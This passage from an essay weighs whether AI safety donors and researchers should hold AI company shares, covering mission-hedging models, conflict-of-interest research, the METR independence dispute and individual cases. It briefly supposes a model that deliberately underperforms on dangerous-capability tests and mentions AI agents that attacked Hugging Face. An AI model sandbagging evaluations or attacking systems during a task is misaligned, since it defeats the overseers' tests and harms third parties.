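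To separate the benefit of hedging from the benefit of buying at a bargain price, suppose AI shares cost 47 percent more today and everything else stays the same. A donor with an *m* of 1 should then own no AI shares beyond those in the index fund. A donor with an *m* of 2 should still put 48 percent in AI shares as a true hedge, but this is worth only about 6 percent of the donor's starting wealth, compared with 41 percent when the shares were also a bargain.

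Donors may also have to pay more for AI shares because other people want the same hedge. In Chen's model, households that buy AI shares to protect their livelihoods can't buy the restricted ones, so they bid up the price of the publicly traded ones.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in 2024 that about half of his stock holdings were in AI companies, especially chip makers. He estimated that AI companies made up about 5 percent of the stock market and might grow to more than 50 percent if AI transformed the economy. An owner of AI shares would then gain ten times as much as the owner of an index fund.

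That argument gets weaker as AI companies grow. If they already make up about 35 percent of the market, as assumed in an earlier calculation, growing to 50 percent would multiply their share by only 1.4, and even becoming the entire market would multiply it by less than three.

*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post, is more optimistic because it measures AI companies against all the world's wealth. It forecasts that their share of that wealth will rise from 4 percent to 60 percent, so the average AI investment would grow fifteenfold relative to the total. With borrowing and clever investment choices, it puts the possible growth at 400-fold, though it calls that figure unstable. One reader replied that borrowing could wipe out an investor whose forecast was only slightly wrong, and that much of the growth might go to new private companies that most people can't invest in.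 The reply is persuasive, particularly about the 400-fold figure.

### Michael Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on how donors should invest, made the most detailed attempt to test the value of AI shares purely as a hedge. In 2022 he asked where an AI safety donor should invest their next dollar, assuming that AI shares earn the same return as the American stock market.

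His donor starts with half of their wealth in a "legacy" asset, such as shares in a company that made them rich, and half in a diversified portfolio. They can sell a little of the legacy asset and put the money into either the diversified portfolio or AI shares. The table gives his main inputs. Volatility is how far a year's return typically falls above or below the average. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

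| Investment | Expected yearly return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shares and bonds | 5% | 9% | 0 |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | −0.1 |
| Legacy asset | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The factor portfolio mostly holds shares that are cheap or have recently risen, along with a fund that follows market trends. Dickens believes this portfolio will beat the market, but he included the global portfolio for readers who don't.

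To estimate how closely AI shares track AI progress, he started with something easier to measure, the correlation between revenue and share prices in 66 American industries over four decades. It averaged 0.21, but fell to 0.04 after he subtracted movements in the market as a whole. He then compared an index of semiconductor companies with yearly improvements on AI tests and found a correlation of 0.17. The S&P 500's correlation was 0.15, so chip makers were barely a better hedge than an ordinary index fund. He thought a carefully chosen set of shares might reach 0.4, and treated 0.5 as the upper limit.

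He also needed to know how much the speed of AI progress varies, because hedging against it only helps if it changes. Estimates of this volatility were about 15 percent based on test scores, 18 to 20 percent based on industry revenues, and only 4 to 9 percent based on Metaculus forecasts. In his main version, money becomes more useful in proportion to AI progress.

The next table shows how closely AI shares would have to follow AI progress to beat the global portfolio.

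| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

The correlations Dickens had measured were mostly too low, and the hedge did worse than the factor portfolio even with optimistic inputs. He was 70 percent confident that AI safety donors should not use their next dollar for mission hedging, and 60 percent confident that they should not buy extra AI shares for any reason. But if AI shares beat the stock market by just one percentage point a year, they were better than the global portfolio even with a correlation of 0.2 and a volatility of 10 percent.

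The diversified portfolio has a higher expected return mainly because the donor can borrow to invest more in it. Dickens compared investments at a volatility of 30 percent. A donor who borrows enough at 2 percent interest to reach that level can expect about 12 percent a year from the global portfolio and 19 percent from the factor portfolio. The same calculation gives about 8 percent for AI shares. So even if AI advances faster than expected and AI shares do well, the borrower may still end up richer than a donor who holds AI shares.

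Dickens compared mission hedging with ordinary hedging. A bakery with a 10 percent profit margin, whose only cost is wheat, loses about half its profit if the price of wheat rises 5 percent. It badly needs protection, and it can buy wheat contracts that follow the price exactly. But if AI advances 5 percent faster than expected, a donor's next dollar becomes only slightly more useful, and no share follows AI progress exactly.

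### How far to trust the result

This conclusion doesn't apply to many AI safety researchers, because they don't borrow to invest. Dickens says investors who can't borrow should probably put some of their next dollar into mission hedging. Without borrowing, the global portfolio has an expected return of 5 percent, less than the 7 percent he assumes for AI shares. The decision is closer for a researcher choosing between AI shares and an index fund that holds only shares, because both have about the same expected return and only the extra volatility of AI shares counts against the hedge.

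That volatility reduces long-term growth. If an investment falls 50 percent and then rises 50 percent, its average return is zero but a quarter of the money has gone. The yearly growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the square of the volatility. In one online exchange about mission hedging, a participant assumed that the market and a set of AI shares had the same average return, but volatilities of 15 and 30 percent. The market then grows by 5 percent a year and the AI shares by 1.6 percent. Over ten years, $10,000 becomes about $16,300 in the market and $11,700 in AI shares. Another participant said that as few as 50 companies provide most of the benefits of diversification, but that assumes the companies are picked at random rather than because they all depend on AI.

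In the same exchange, the value of the hedge depended heavily on *m*. The hedge was worth minus 1.1 percent a year if money was 10 times as useful when AI arrived early, and plus 24 percent a year if it was 100 times as useful.

Dickens's correlations are also very uncertain. The comparison with semiconductor shares covers 2008 to 2021, which gives at most 13 yearly changes. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Comparing prices and progress in the same year may also make the hedge look worse than it is, because investors anticipate progress and share prices can rise a year or two before the better systems appear.

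The available shares have also changed since 2022, when Dickens noted that the companies doing the best AI research were giants such as Google, whose share prices had little to do with AI. Four years later, an investor can buy shares in Anthropic, which sells almost nothing but AI, and the giants spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Both changes should raise the correlation between AI shares and AI progress, though nobody appears to have repeated his calculation with newer data.

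Dickens assumes that money becomes steadily more useful as AI speeds up, a weakness that newer data can't fix. He admits that he more or less made up his formulas. He also tried an alternative in which savings grow until transformative AI arrives and then pay for research that might make it safe. In that version, mission hedging lost to ordinary investing for every plausible set of numbers he tried.

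In another model, safety research works only if enough of it gets done in time. Faster AI could then make money less useful, because the field would miss the deadline with or without the donation. A donor who believes this should hold assets that do well when AI is slow, which is the opposite of mission hedging. Dickens preferred to think of research as drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might solve the problem. With less time there are fewer draws, so each matters more. Both models are reasonable, but the second favors assets that do well when AI is fast, such as AI company shares.

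### When share prices and danger part ways

Dickens measured the connection between share prices and AI progress, but a donor wants money when AI is dangerous. If somebody invented a reliable way to control powerful AI systems, companies could sell them for far more uses. Share prices would then rise as the danger fell, and the donor would have the most money after the problem had gone away.

Shares can also fall while the danger grows. One reader of Hillebrandt's essay pointed out that producing more oil doesn't always make oil companies richer. Higher demand raises both output and prices, but new wells raise output and lower prices. The same could happen with AI if competition forced prices down, and cheap, powerful AI that everybody can use could be more dangerous than expensive AI that only a few people can use.

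This possibility makes a big difference to the example. Suppose that in half of the fast cases competition passes the gains to customers, so that $1 in AI shares becomes only $2 while the index fund still becomes $4. The best allocation to AI shares then falls from 98 percent to 19 percent for a donor with an *m* of 2, and from 57 percent to zero for a donor with an *m* of 1.

A second problem is that the danger may arrive before the donor can spend the money. Dickens thought the hedge could work only if AI took off slowly enough for donors to collect their gains and spend them on research. He put a 70 percent chance on a fast takeoff. Another participant in these discussions expected AI shares to rise sharply but thought catastrophe might follow within months. In that time, a donor could sell public shares and pay for advertising or computing power, but could hardly train new researchers.

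A chance that the money comes too late reduces *m*. If money would be twice as useful in the fast case, but the owner has a 70 percent chance of having no time to spend it, the effective *m* is 0.6. The best allocation to AI is then 26 percent, the same as for the saver who cared only about their own comfort. Shares that the owner can't yet sell are even worse, since their price can peak and collapse before the lock-up ends.

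A law that delays dangerous AI systems would probably lower the price of AI shares. A hedge is supposed to pay less when the danger falls, so a donor can accept this loss, just as the anti-smoking foundation can accept losing money when a tobacco company fails. But the donor may need cash just after the law passes, because companies may challenge it in court or lobby to repeal it, and the delay helps only if people use the extra time. A donor who held AI shares would then have less money for this work.

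Some laws would raise share prices instead. Strict safety tests that only the largest developers could afford might reduce the danger while protecting those companies from competition, and their shares would rise. The hedge depends on how a law affects profits, which can be quite different from how it affects safety.

### When every donor owns the same shares

The calculations so far ignore other donors. How useful one donor's money is depends on how much the whole field has, and much of the field's money is already in AI shares. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates that people who will spend well on AI safety own about 7 percent of Anthropic. At the listing's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that was roughly $105 billion. The same post estimates that donors would give AI safety nonprofits only about $1.6 billion in 2026.

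The post calls AI safety donors "massively overexposed" to Anthropic and recommends that shareholders sell most of their stake as soon as they can. One reason is the risk. Another is that if Anthropic succeeds, other safety donors will be rich too, so each dollar will matter less. The author also thinks there will be less left for donations to fix if Anthropic succeeds. Money may therefore be most useful if a competitor wins, and Anthropic shares are a poor way to have money in that case.

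The post makes this argument against one company's shares and still favours investing heavily in AI, but a version of it applies to AI shares as a group. Suppose the whole field has 98 percent of its wealth in AI shares, with the payoffs in the example. A small donor who cares about the field's total budget should then buy more AI shares only if *m* is above 2. If *m* is below 2, the donor should hold the index fund, which large donors own little of, even though the formula gives 57 percent in AI shares for a lone donor with an *m* of 1. (Here *m* excludes the effect of other donors' wealth, which the calculation already includes.)

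In 2024, Todd warned of what could happen if they all owned the same thing. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half in 2018 and again in 2022. He used option prices to estimate the chance of another such fall within a year at about 15 percent. A reader who used a different method, also based on option prices, got about 5 percent. Charities had to plan for the risk either way.

A crash in AI shares would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were falling too, so Todd thought donors might lose half of their capital. Charities would cut projects, which would damage morale. He also expected people who had warned loudly about AI to look foolish for a while, which would make it harder to pass laws.

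A crash like this would hurt many AI safety researchers twice. For example, a researcher might earn $100,000 a year at a charity funded by AI shareholders and have $100,000 in savings, including $57,000 in AI shares. If those shares halve in value, the researcher loses $28,500. If the charity's donors also cut back, the researcher may lose the salary too, at a time when other charities aren't hiring. A researcher whose pay depends on AI wealth has a large stake in AI even without owning any shares.

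A defender of mission hedging would reply that a crash means AI is advancing more slowly, so the field needs less money. Todd partly agrees, saying that a 50 percent fall might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years. But a recession or a rise in interest rates could cause the same crash without slowing AI much. Charities also can't easily shrink and grow again. A research team that breaks up in a bad year may take several years to replace, even if the money comes back within a year.

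### Other ways to have money in time

Dickens's favoured alternative, borrowing to buy a diversified portfolio, also has serious risks. To reach 30 percent volatility with the global portfolio, a donor would have to borrow about $2.33 for each dollar of their own, so a 30 percent fall in the portfolio would leave them with nothing. Dickens calculated that even well-diversified investors with this much volatility would have lost about 85 percent in the Great Depression and 70 percent in 2008.

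The benefit also depends on cheap loans. At 2 percent interest, borrowing raises the global portfolio's expected return from 5 to 12 percent. If the interest rate equals the portfolio's original 5 percent return, borrowing adds a lot of risk but no expected return. Researchers who may need their savings to leave a job can't take that risk, whatever is best for a large foundation.

Investors can also hedge through interest rates, without owning shares in any AI company. *AI Oriented Investments* describes an investor who sold interest-rate futures for 2029 to 2032, a trade that profits if AI makes rates rise. But bond yields fell around the major AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, so a similar bet on long-term rates would have lost money then.

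A bank could in principle sell a contract that pays out when AI progress speeds up. Dickens thought it would be too expensive, because new financial products usually are, and even a modest loss of return would outweigh the benefit of following AI progress much more closely.

Roth Tran suggests that an endowment worried about helping a company could buy another asset whose value rises with the same problem, such as shares in a maker of medical devices that smokers need. For AI, that asset might be shares in electricity suppliers, since data centres need a lot of power. But these shares would gain less than those of chip makers if AI boomed, and a donor who bought them in a funding round would still be helping to build the data centres.

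AI shares are most like the bakery's wheat contracts when the donor plans to buy computing power. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* proposes spending tens of billions of dollars on computing power in the critical period, mainly to run AI systems that do safety research. Suppose a project needs a fixed number of chips, and fast progress makes them ten times as expensive to rent. In the example, AI shares also grow tenfold, so the donor can still afford all the chips, while an index fund would pay for only 40 percent of them. This is a good reason to hold some shares in chip makers or cloud companies, provided those companies will still rent to outsiders when they could use every chip for their own AI projects.

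## How owning shares affects judgement and credibility

AI shares can fund safety work, but the money is of little use if the shareholders stop noticing danger or nobody believes them when they report it. Premise 5 of the defence is that the benefit of the money outweighs the harm that owning the shares does to judgement and credibility.

Medicine's standard definition of a conflict of interest, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave in 1993, is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. Under this definition, someone who tests a developer's models while owning its shares has a conflict from the start, even before the shares have influenced their judgement. Owning the same shares would not create a conflict for a biologist who studies beetles, because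 nobody relies on their judgement of AI.

Having a conflict of interest is different from being biased by it or appearing to have one. A researcher who secretly owns shares has a conflict that nobody else can see, and a false rumour can make a researcher appear to have a conflict when none exists. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers both cases by defining a conflict as an actual or perceived clash between a person's private interests and their official responsibilities. Experiments can help show whether financial stakes bias people, but how bad a stake looks depends on the observer.

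### A finding that would cut the price by 20 percent

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion owns $2 million of its shares. They find signs that its newest model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills. Reporting this would delay the release, and they expect the share price to fall by 20 percent as a result. They would lose $400,000, and shareholders in total would lose $300 billion. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would prevent 8,200 expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion.

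A researcher who kept quiet would be accepting one expected death for every $49 they saved. Hardly anyone would do that knowingly, though fear for their own life wouldn't be the reason. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $14 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, cutting the researcher's own risk by one in a million is worth about $14 to them, and the money they would save by keeping quiet is worth nearly 30,000 times as much. Shareholders therefore don't show that their interests match everyone else's by pointing out that extinction would kill them too.

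The researcher could also claim to be thinking of the other shareholders, since 8,200 lives at $14 million each come to about $115 billion, much less than the $300 billion fall in the value of the shares. But this wrongly counts the whole fall as a loss to the world. If the model really is dangerous, the shares were never worth $1.5 trillion, and silence only lets their owners pass the loss on to people who buy before the truth comes out. (The researcher can't legally sell first, because that would be trading on important information the public doesn't have.) The argument that a fall in the price would help a more reckless competitor is harder to dismiss. It might be true, but a researcher with $400,000 at stake also has a financial reason to believe it.

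Owning shares is more likely to bias how a researcher reads the evidence than to make them knowingly trade lives for money. Suppose a test shows signs of danger that might only be a quirk of the test. The researcher would report any danger they thought at least 10 percent likely to be real, and an unbiased reading would put this one at 12 percent. A slight bias could lower their estimate below 10 percent and keep them quiet without their ever feeling that they had chosen the money.

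The last two columns show how far the chance of reporting the finding would have to fall, in percentage points, to cancel the good done by the shares. They assume that the researcher gives all the money to charity and that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Refusing the shares, with nothing in exchange, gives up $2 million, enough to save 400 lives. Selling them after they vest gives up only the extra return they might have earned, assumed here to be 20 percent.

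| Choice | Extra money to give away | Report cuts extinction risk by 1 in a million | Report cuts it by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the shares instead of refusing them | $2 million | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Keep the shares instead of selling them | $400,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If owning the shares makes the researcher 10 percentage points less likely to report the finding, it does more harm than good in all four cases. But the figures in the table apply only if the researcher is certain to come across such a finding. If the chance is only 1 percent, every figure is 100 times larger, and a 10-point bias does more harm than the money does good only in the last case, and barely. Premise 5 is therefore much easier to defend for a theorist who will never judge whether a model is safe to release than for the person who runs the tests.

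### Evidence that stakes bias people

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same testimony from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the injured rider, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each privately guessed what a real judge would award and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. The riders' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when people knew their roles before reading the testimony, and about $6,900 higher when they learned their roles afterwards.

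People in both groups earned the most by guessing honestly, so they most likely interpreted the testimony in their own favour without meaning to. Similarly, a researcher who owns shares knows which conclusion would benefit them financially before they see any test results.

Professionals do this too. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that a company doing business with it had. The first group was about 30 percent more likely to accept the accounts, even though the client was imaginary and the auditors had no money at stake.

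People also find this influence easier to see in others than in themselves. When Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed about a hundred trainee doctors in 2001, 61 percent said drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed the same of other doctors.

The largest body of evidence from actual research also comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the Cochrane network, covered 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded ones were 27 percent more likely to find that the treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results. They were no worse than the others by the usual measures of quality, so much of the bias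 probably enters elsewhere, for example when a company compares its drug with a poor dose of a competitor's or doesn't publish a disappointing trial.

Some of the difference may have an innocent cause, since companies have good reason to fund trials of treatments they expect to work. But that can't easily explain the results of trials comparing newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. Stephan Heres and colleagues found in 2006 that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 percent of the company-funded trials, even where another company's trial of the same two drugs had found the opposite.

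In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely.

| What earned the adviser more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
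| A high guess, without telling the guesser | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, after telling the guesser | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Some advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. Since advisers could exaggerate on purpose, this experiment is weaker evidence of unconscious bias than the lawsuit or the audits.

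Those two experiments are the closest match for AI safety, where people judge ambiguous evidence and may not learn for years whether they were right. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release means weighing many imperfect tests, which leaves more room for bias. But the experiments' participants had no reputation at stake and no colleagues to check their work. The Cochrane results are a better guide to how companies test their own products than to how one employee with shares behaves.

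Nobody appears to have compared the judgements of AI researchers who own shares with those of similar researchers who don't. The closest work measures how common financial ties are. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. They found that more than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies, but they didn't measure whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible, because somebody could ask its staff to judge similar ambiguous results before and after they sell their shares.

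### Kokotajlo, Carlsmith and Thomas

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his stake was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

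The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. In June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a right to warn the public about dangers. He now campaigns for AI safety, and Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that he warned about Anthropic and OpenAI on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2026.

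An agreement like OpenAI's can silence people without biasing them, so a former employee might see a danger clearly and still say nothing. OpenAI's agreement also barred signers from mentioning it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and lost nothing in the end, but he couldn't have known that at the time, so his refusal was still good evidence that he meant what he said.

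Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies the risk from AI, accepted Anthropic shares knowing that they created a conflict of interest. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he took a job working on Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He planned to live in a way that would leave him comfortable if he quit or his shares lost their value, but he recognised that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

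One reader asked why he felt comfortable taking the shares at all. The reader thought somebody in such a job should, as a basic precaution, make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Shares might bias employees who influence safety decisions, or make them unwilling to lose money by doing what they know is best for the world. He thought refusing the shares would do much to prevent both problems, although people on a cash salary can also be afraid to make trouble. He weighed this against the donations he could make, his own security, his freedom to fund his own projects, and help for his family. He provisionally planned to accept the shares and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

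Carlsmith's answer is franker than most because he doesn't pretend to want the money only for charity. But his precaution mainly protects him from hardship. A person who can live comfortably without $2 million in shares still loses $400,000 if the share price falls by a fifth. The reader's objection also applies much more strongly to his job than to most others at Anthropic, since so many people will rely on how Claude behaves.

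Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said they had never noticed their shares influencing them when they argued for safety measures that would cost the company money. The example of the trainee doctors suggests this is weak evidence, and the employee accepted that outsiders needn't believe it. Their better argument was that colleagues planned to donate vastly more to similar causes, so the employee would want Anthropic to succeed almost as much if they owned no shares. This is plausible, but if the prospect of colleagues' donations biases people, giving up their own shares will leave most of that bias in place.

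Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026 that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of getting through the situation alive. There is no obvious reason to doubt him. If he owned a hypothetical $10 million of shares, giving them up would cost him about 12 cents for each of the 82 million lives he could expect to save.

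But nobody will ever offer Thomas that trade. The choices researchers face are more like the one in the example, where the benefit is perhaps one in a million and the evidence is unclear. His statement is good evidence about what he values, but much weaker evidence about whether he would recognise when to act on it, because someone willing to give up everything for safety can still be too slow to see that safety requires it.

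### Whether warnings of extinction are advertising

Many people don't believe these warnings because they think the companies benefit from them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that serve an industry or one of its companies, such as rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weren't faking their fear. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere and thought this made the company hypocritical, because it benefits from treating safety as a problem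 it can solve.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be honest and still help to sell the product. Investors who have put enormous sums into AI need to believe that it is extremely powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation suggests that it is powerful enough for office tasks such as answering emails. Coxon insists that the fear was not a marketing stunt, but this doesn't answer Serazio's argument, because he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

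Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt that fear of extinction sells software. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If fear sold software, the companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. His argument is more plausible for investors than for customers, since investors may hear "this could kill everyone" as "this will be worth trillions".

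A warning's effect on the share price depends on how its audience responds. The price may rise if investors are convinced that AI is powerful and don't expect the government to act, but it will probably fall if voters are convinced and demand a halt. A shareholder who warns about extinction and asks for a ban on the next generation of models would lose money if the ban passed, while one who asks for expensive safety rules that only three companies can afford might profit. Listeners should therefore pay more attention to what the speaker proposes than to how frightened they sound.

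### The dispute over METR

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and reviews developers' claims about risk. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators such as METR work inside it with access like an employee's. Two days later, Bass (2026) claimed on X to have audited Anthropic's finances and called for a Congressional investigation. He argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR, and that METR therefore cannot let Anthropic fail. He also claimed that the same shares pay for journalism that spreads fear of AI and creates demand for METR's work.

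Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had drawn nearly five million views, but did not check whether the post was true. The table compares the post's main claims with the public record.

| Bass's claim | What the record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation has more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirms that a foundation has shares. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the valuation of May 2026 | The holding is real, but Bass treats an upper limit as a minimum |
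| The shares are most of the Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio | Its latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic | Unproven |
| METR depends on this money | METR's public list of funders names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete | Unproven |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR denies taking money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models | No evidence of payment |
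| The same donors fund journalism about AI danger | Coefficient Giving supplied most of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's funding as of 2025 | Documented, but control of the reporting is not |

Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. That answers a charge of greed, but not the charge that a foundation with more money has more influence over the field, or that the people it supports would like it to have more. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, but Good Ventures is its founding partner, so Coefficient's grantees may still care a great deal about Good Ventures' wealth. The Tarbell Center says its donors have no control over what its journalists write.

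METR won't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. According to Protos, it announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and it states in its policy that it has never been paid to assess a named company. Its published funders include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so it probably wouldn't close if Anthropic's shares crashed.

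Some links between METR and Anthropic's investors are easier to document than the one Bass describes. METR's list includes Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises mainly Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first round. In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) also recommended about $1.5 million for the organisation from which METR later separated. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Karnofsky had disclosed this publicly and said that he often opened meetings by mentioning it. These links don't show how much of METR's income depends on Anthropic's success, but they are a reason to ask.

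Bass also offers no evidence that METR's findings are wrong. Protos describes the allegation as including "curiously positive safety reviews", but the record on that is mixed. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems that automate research, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's models were being used inside the company. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) dropped that objection in light of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but kept the doubts about the survey.

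An evaluator on a company's payroll would be unlikely to publish such complaints. But Mowshowitz summarises one METR review as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk was low, and criticising a company's methods harms it much less than concluding that it can't release a model. METR may agree with Anthropic because Anthropic is right. The clearest test of METR's independence will be whether it disagrees when Anthropic is wrong.

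Gyges's objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) is stronger than Bass's because it relies on METR's own disclosures. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules would generally disqualify auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audited. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any powers METR has. In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic, on equipment the company supplied. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). All of these problems would remain if Moskovitz's foundation sold every share it owns.

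Owning shares in one AI company can also cast doubt on criticism of its competitors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient helped to start Redwood Research and still funds it. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how much Redwood depends on Coefficient's funding. A donor with Anthropic shares might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. That possibility is a reason for others to check Redwood's work, but it isn't evidence that the work is flawed.

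Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extends the charge to other organisations that warn about AI. If sharing donors with Anthropic's supporters were enough to discredit a group, almost all of the AI safety field would be discredited, including many of Anthropic's harshest critics.

### How donors shape research

Donors can change what a field believes without asking anyone to change their mind. Suppose a field has $100 million, with half funding technical research and half funding campaigns for a pause in AI development. New donors then add $100 million and give 90 percent of it to research. The researchers now have 70 percent of the money, so they hire most of the newcomers and train most of the students. A few years later, a survey of the field would find much less support for a pause, even if everyone answered honestly.

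One critic expects money from Anthropic's founders and employees to have this effect. He thinks these donors assume that researchers can solve alignment within a few years, given enough talent and money, and that building more advanced AI helps. He expects groups that consider Anthropic as reckless as its competitors to get little, and the researchers who get the rest to give the industry a reassuring image. An advocate of political work replied that the money would probably go overwhelmingly to technical research, but that such research was still worth pursuing. Even an Anthropic employee expected the donations to be significantly biased in the company's favour.

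The critic is probably right about where most of the money will go, but the donors' opinions are only part of the reason. Anthropic's matching plan and American tax law both favour charities over lobbying groups.

Investing in a company may also make it socially harder to criticise the company later. A critic raised this concern in reply to Tallinn, who had described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said he was open to improving it. Giving away the proceeds doesn't remove this pressure, because the investor still has friends at the company and a past decision to defend.

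Donors who hold AI shares for charity may be biased even if they spend none of the money on themselves. Most people who give to charity would like to give away a billion dollars, and a pause in AI development might prevent that. In a 2024 discussion of Benjamin Todd's warning about a crash, one participant mocked the kind of donor who would support a pause, if one were possible, once their Anthropic shares had risen another tenfold.

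Todd shared the worry about bias and credibility, but he doubted that the harm was large enough to cancel the tenfold advantage he thought AI shares might have over an index fund. He still felt uneasy about it. His comparison is reasonable for a donor whose main contribution is money, but much less so for a researcher who has $20,000 in shares and advises the government. That researcher's judgement is worth far more than anything they could donate, so even a small loss of trust could outweigh a tenfold gain.

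### Warnings against interest, other biases and purity

People usually find a statement more believable when the speaker could lose something by making it. A shareholder who calls for a halt to AI development risks their own money, so owning shares might make their warning more credible. This requires the audience to know about the shares and agree that the warning would lower the share price. In the discussion of Carlsmith's decision, one participant thought shares could add credibility inside a company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a safety measure will reduce the value of everyone's shares, including their own. The same participant doubted that shares add credibility in public, because so many people already think that talk of extinction is good for business.

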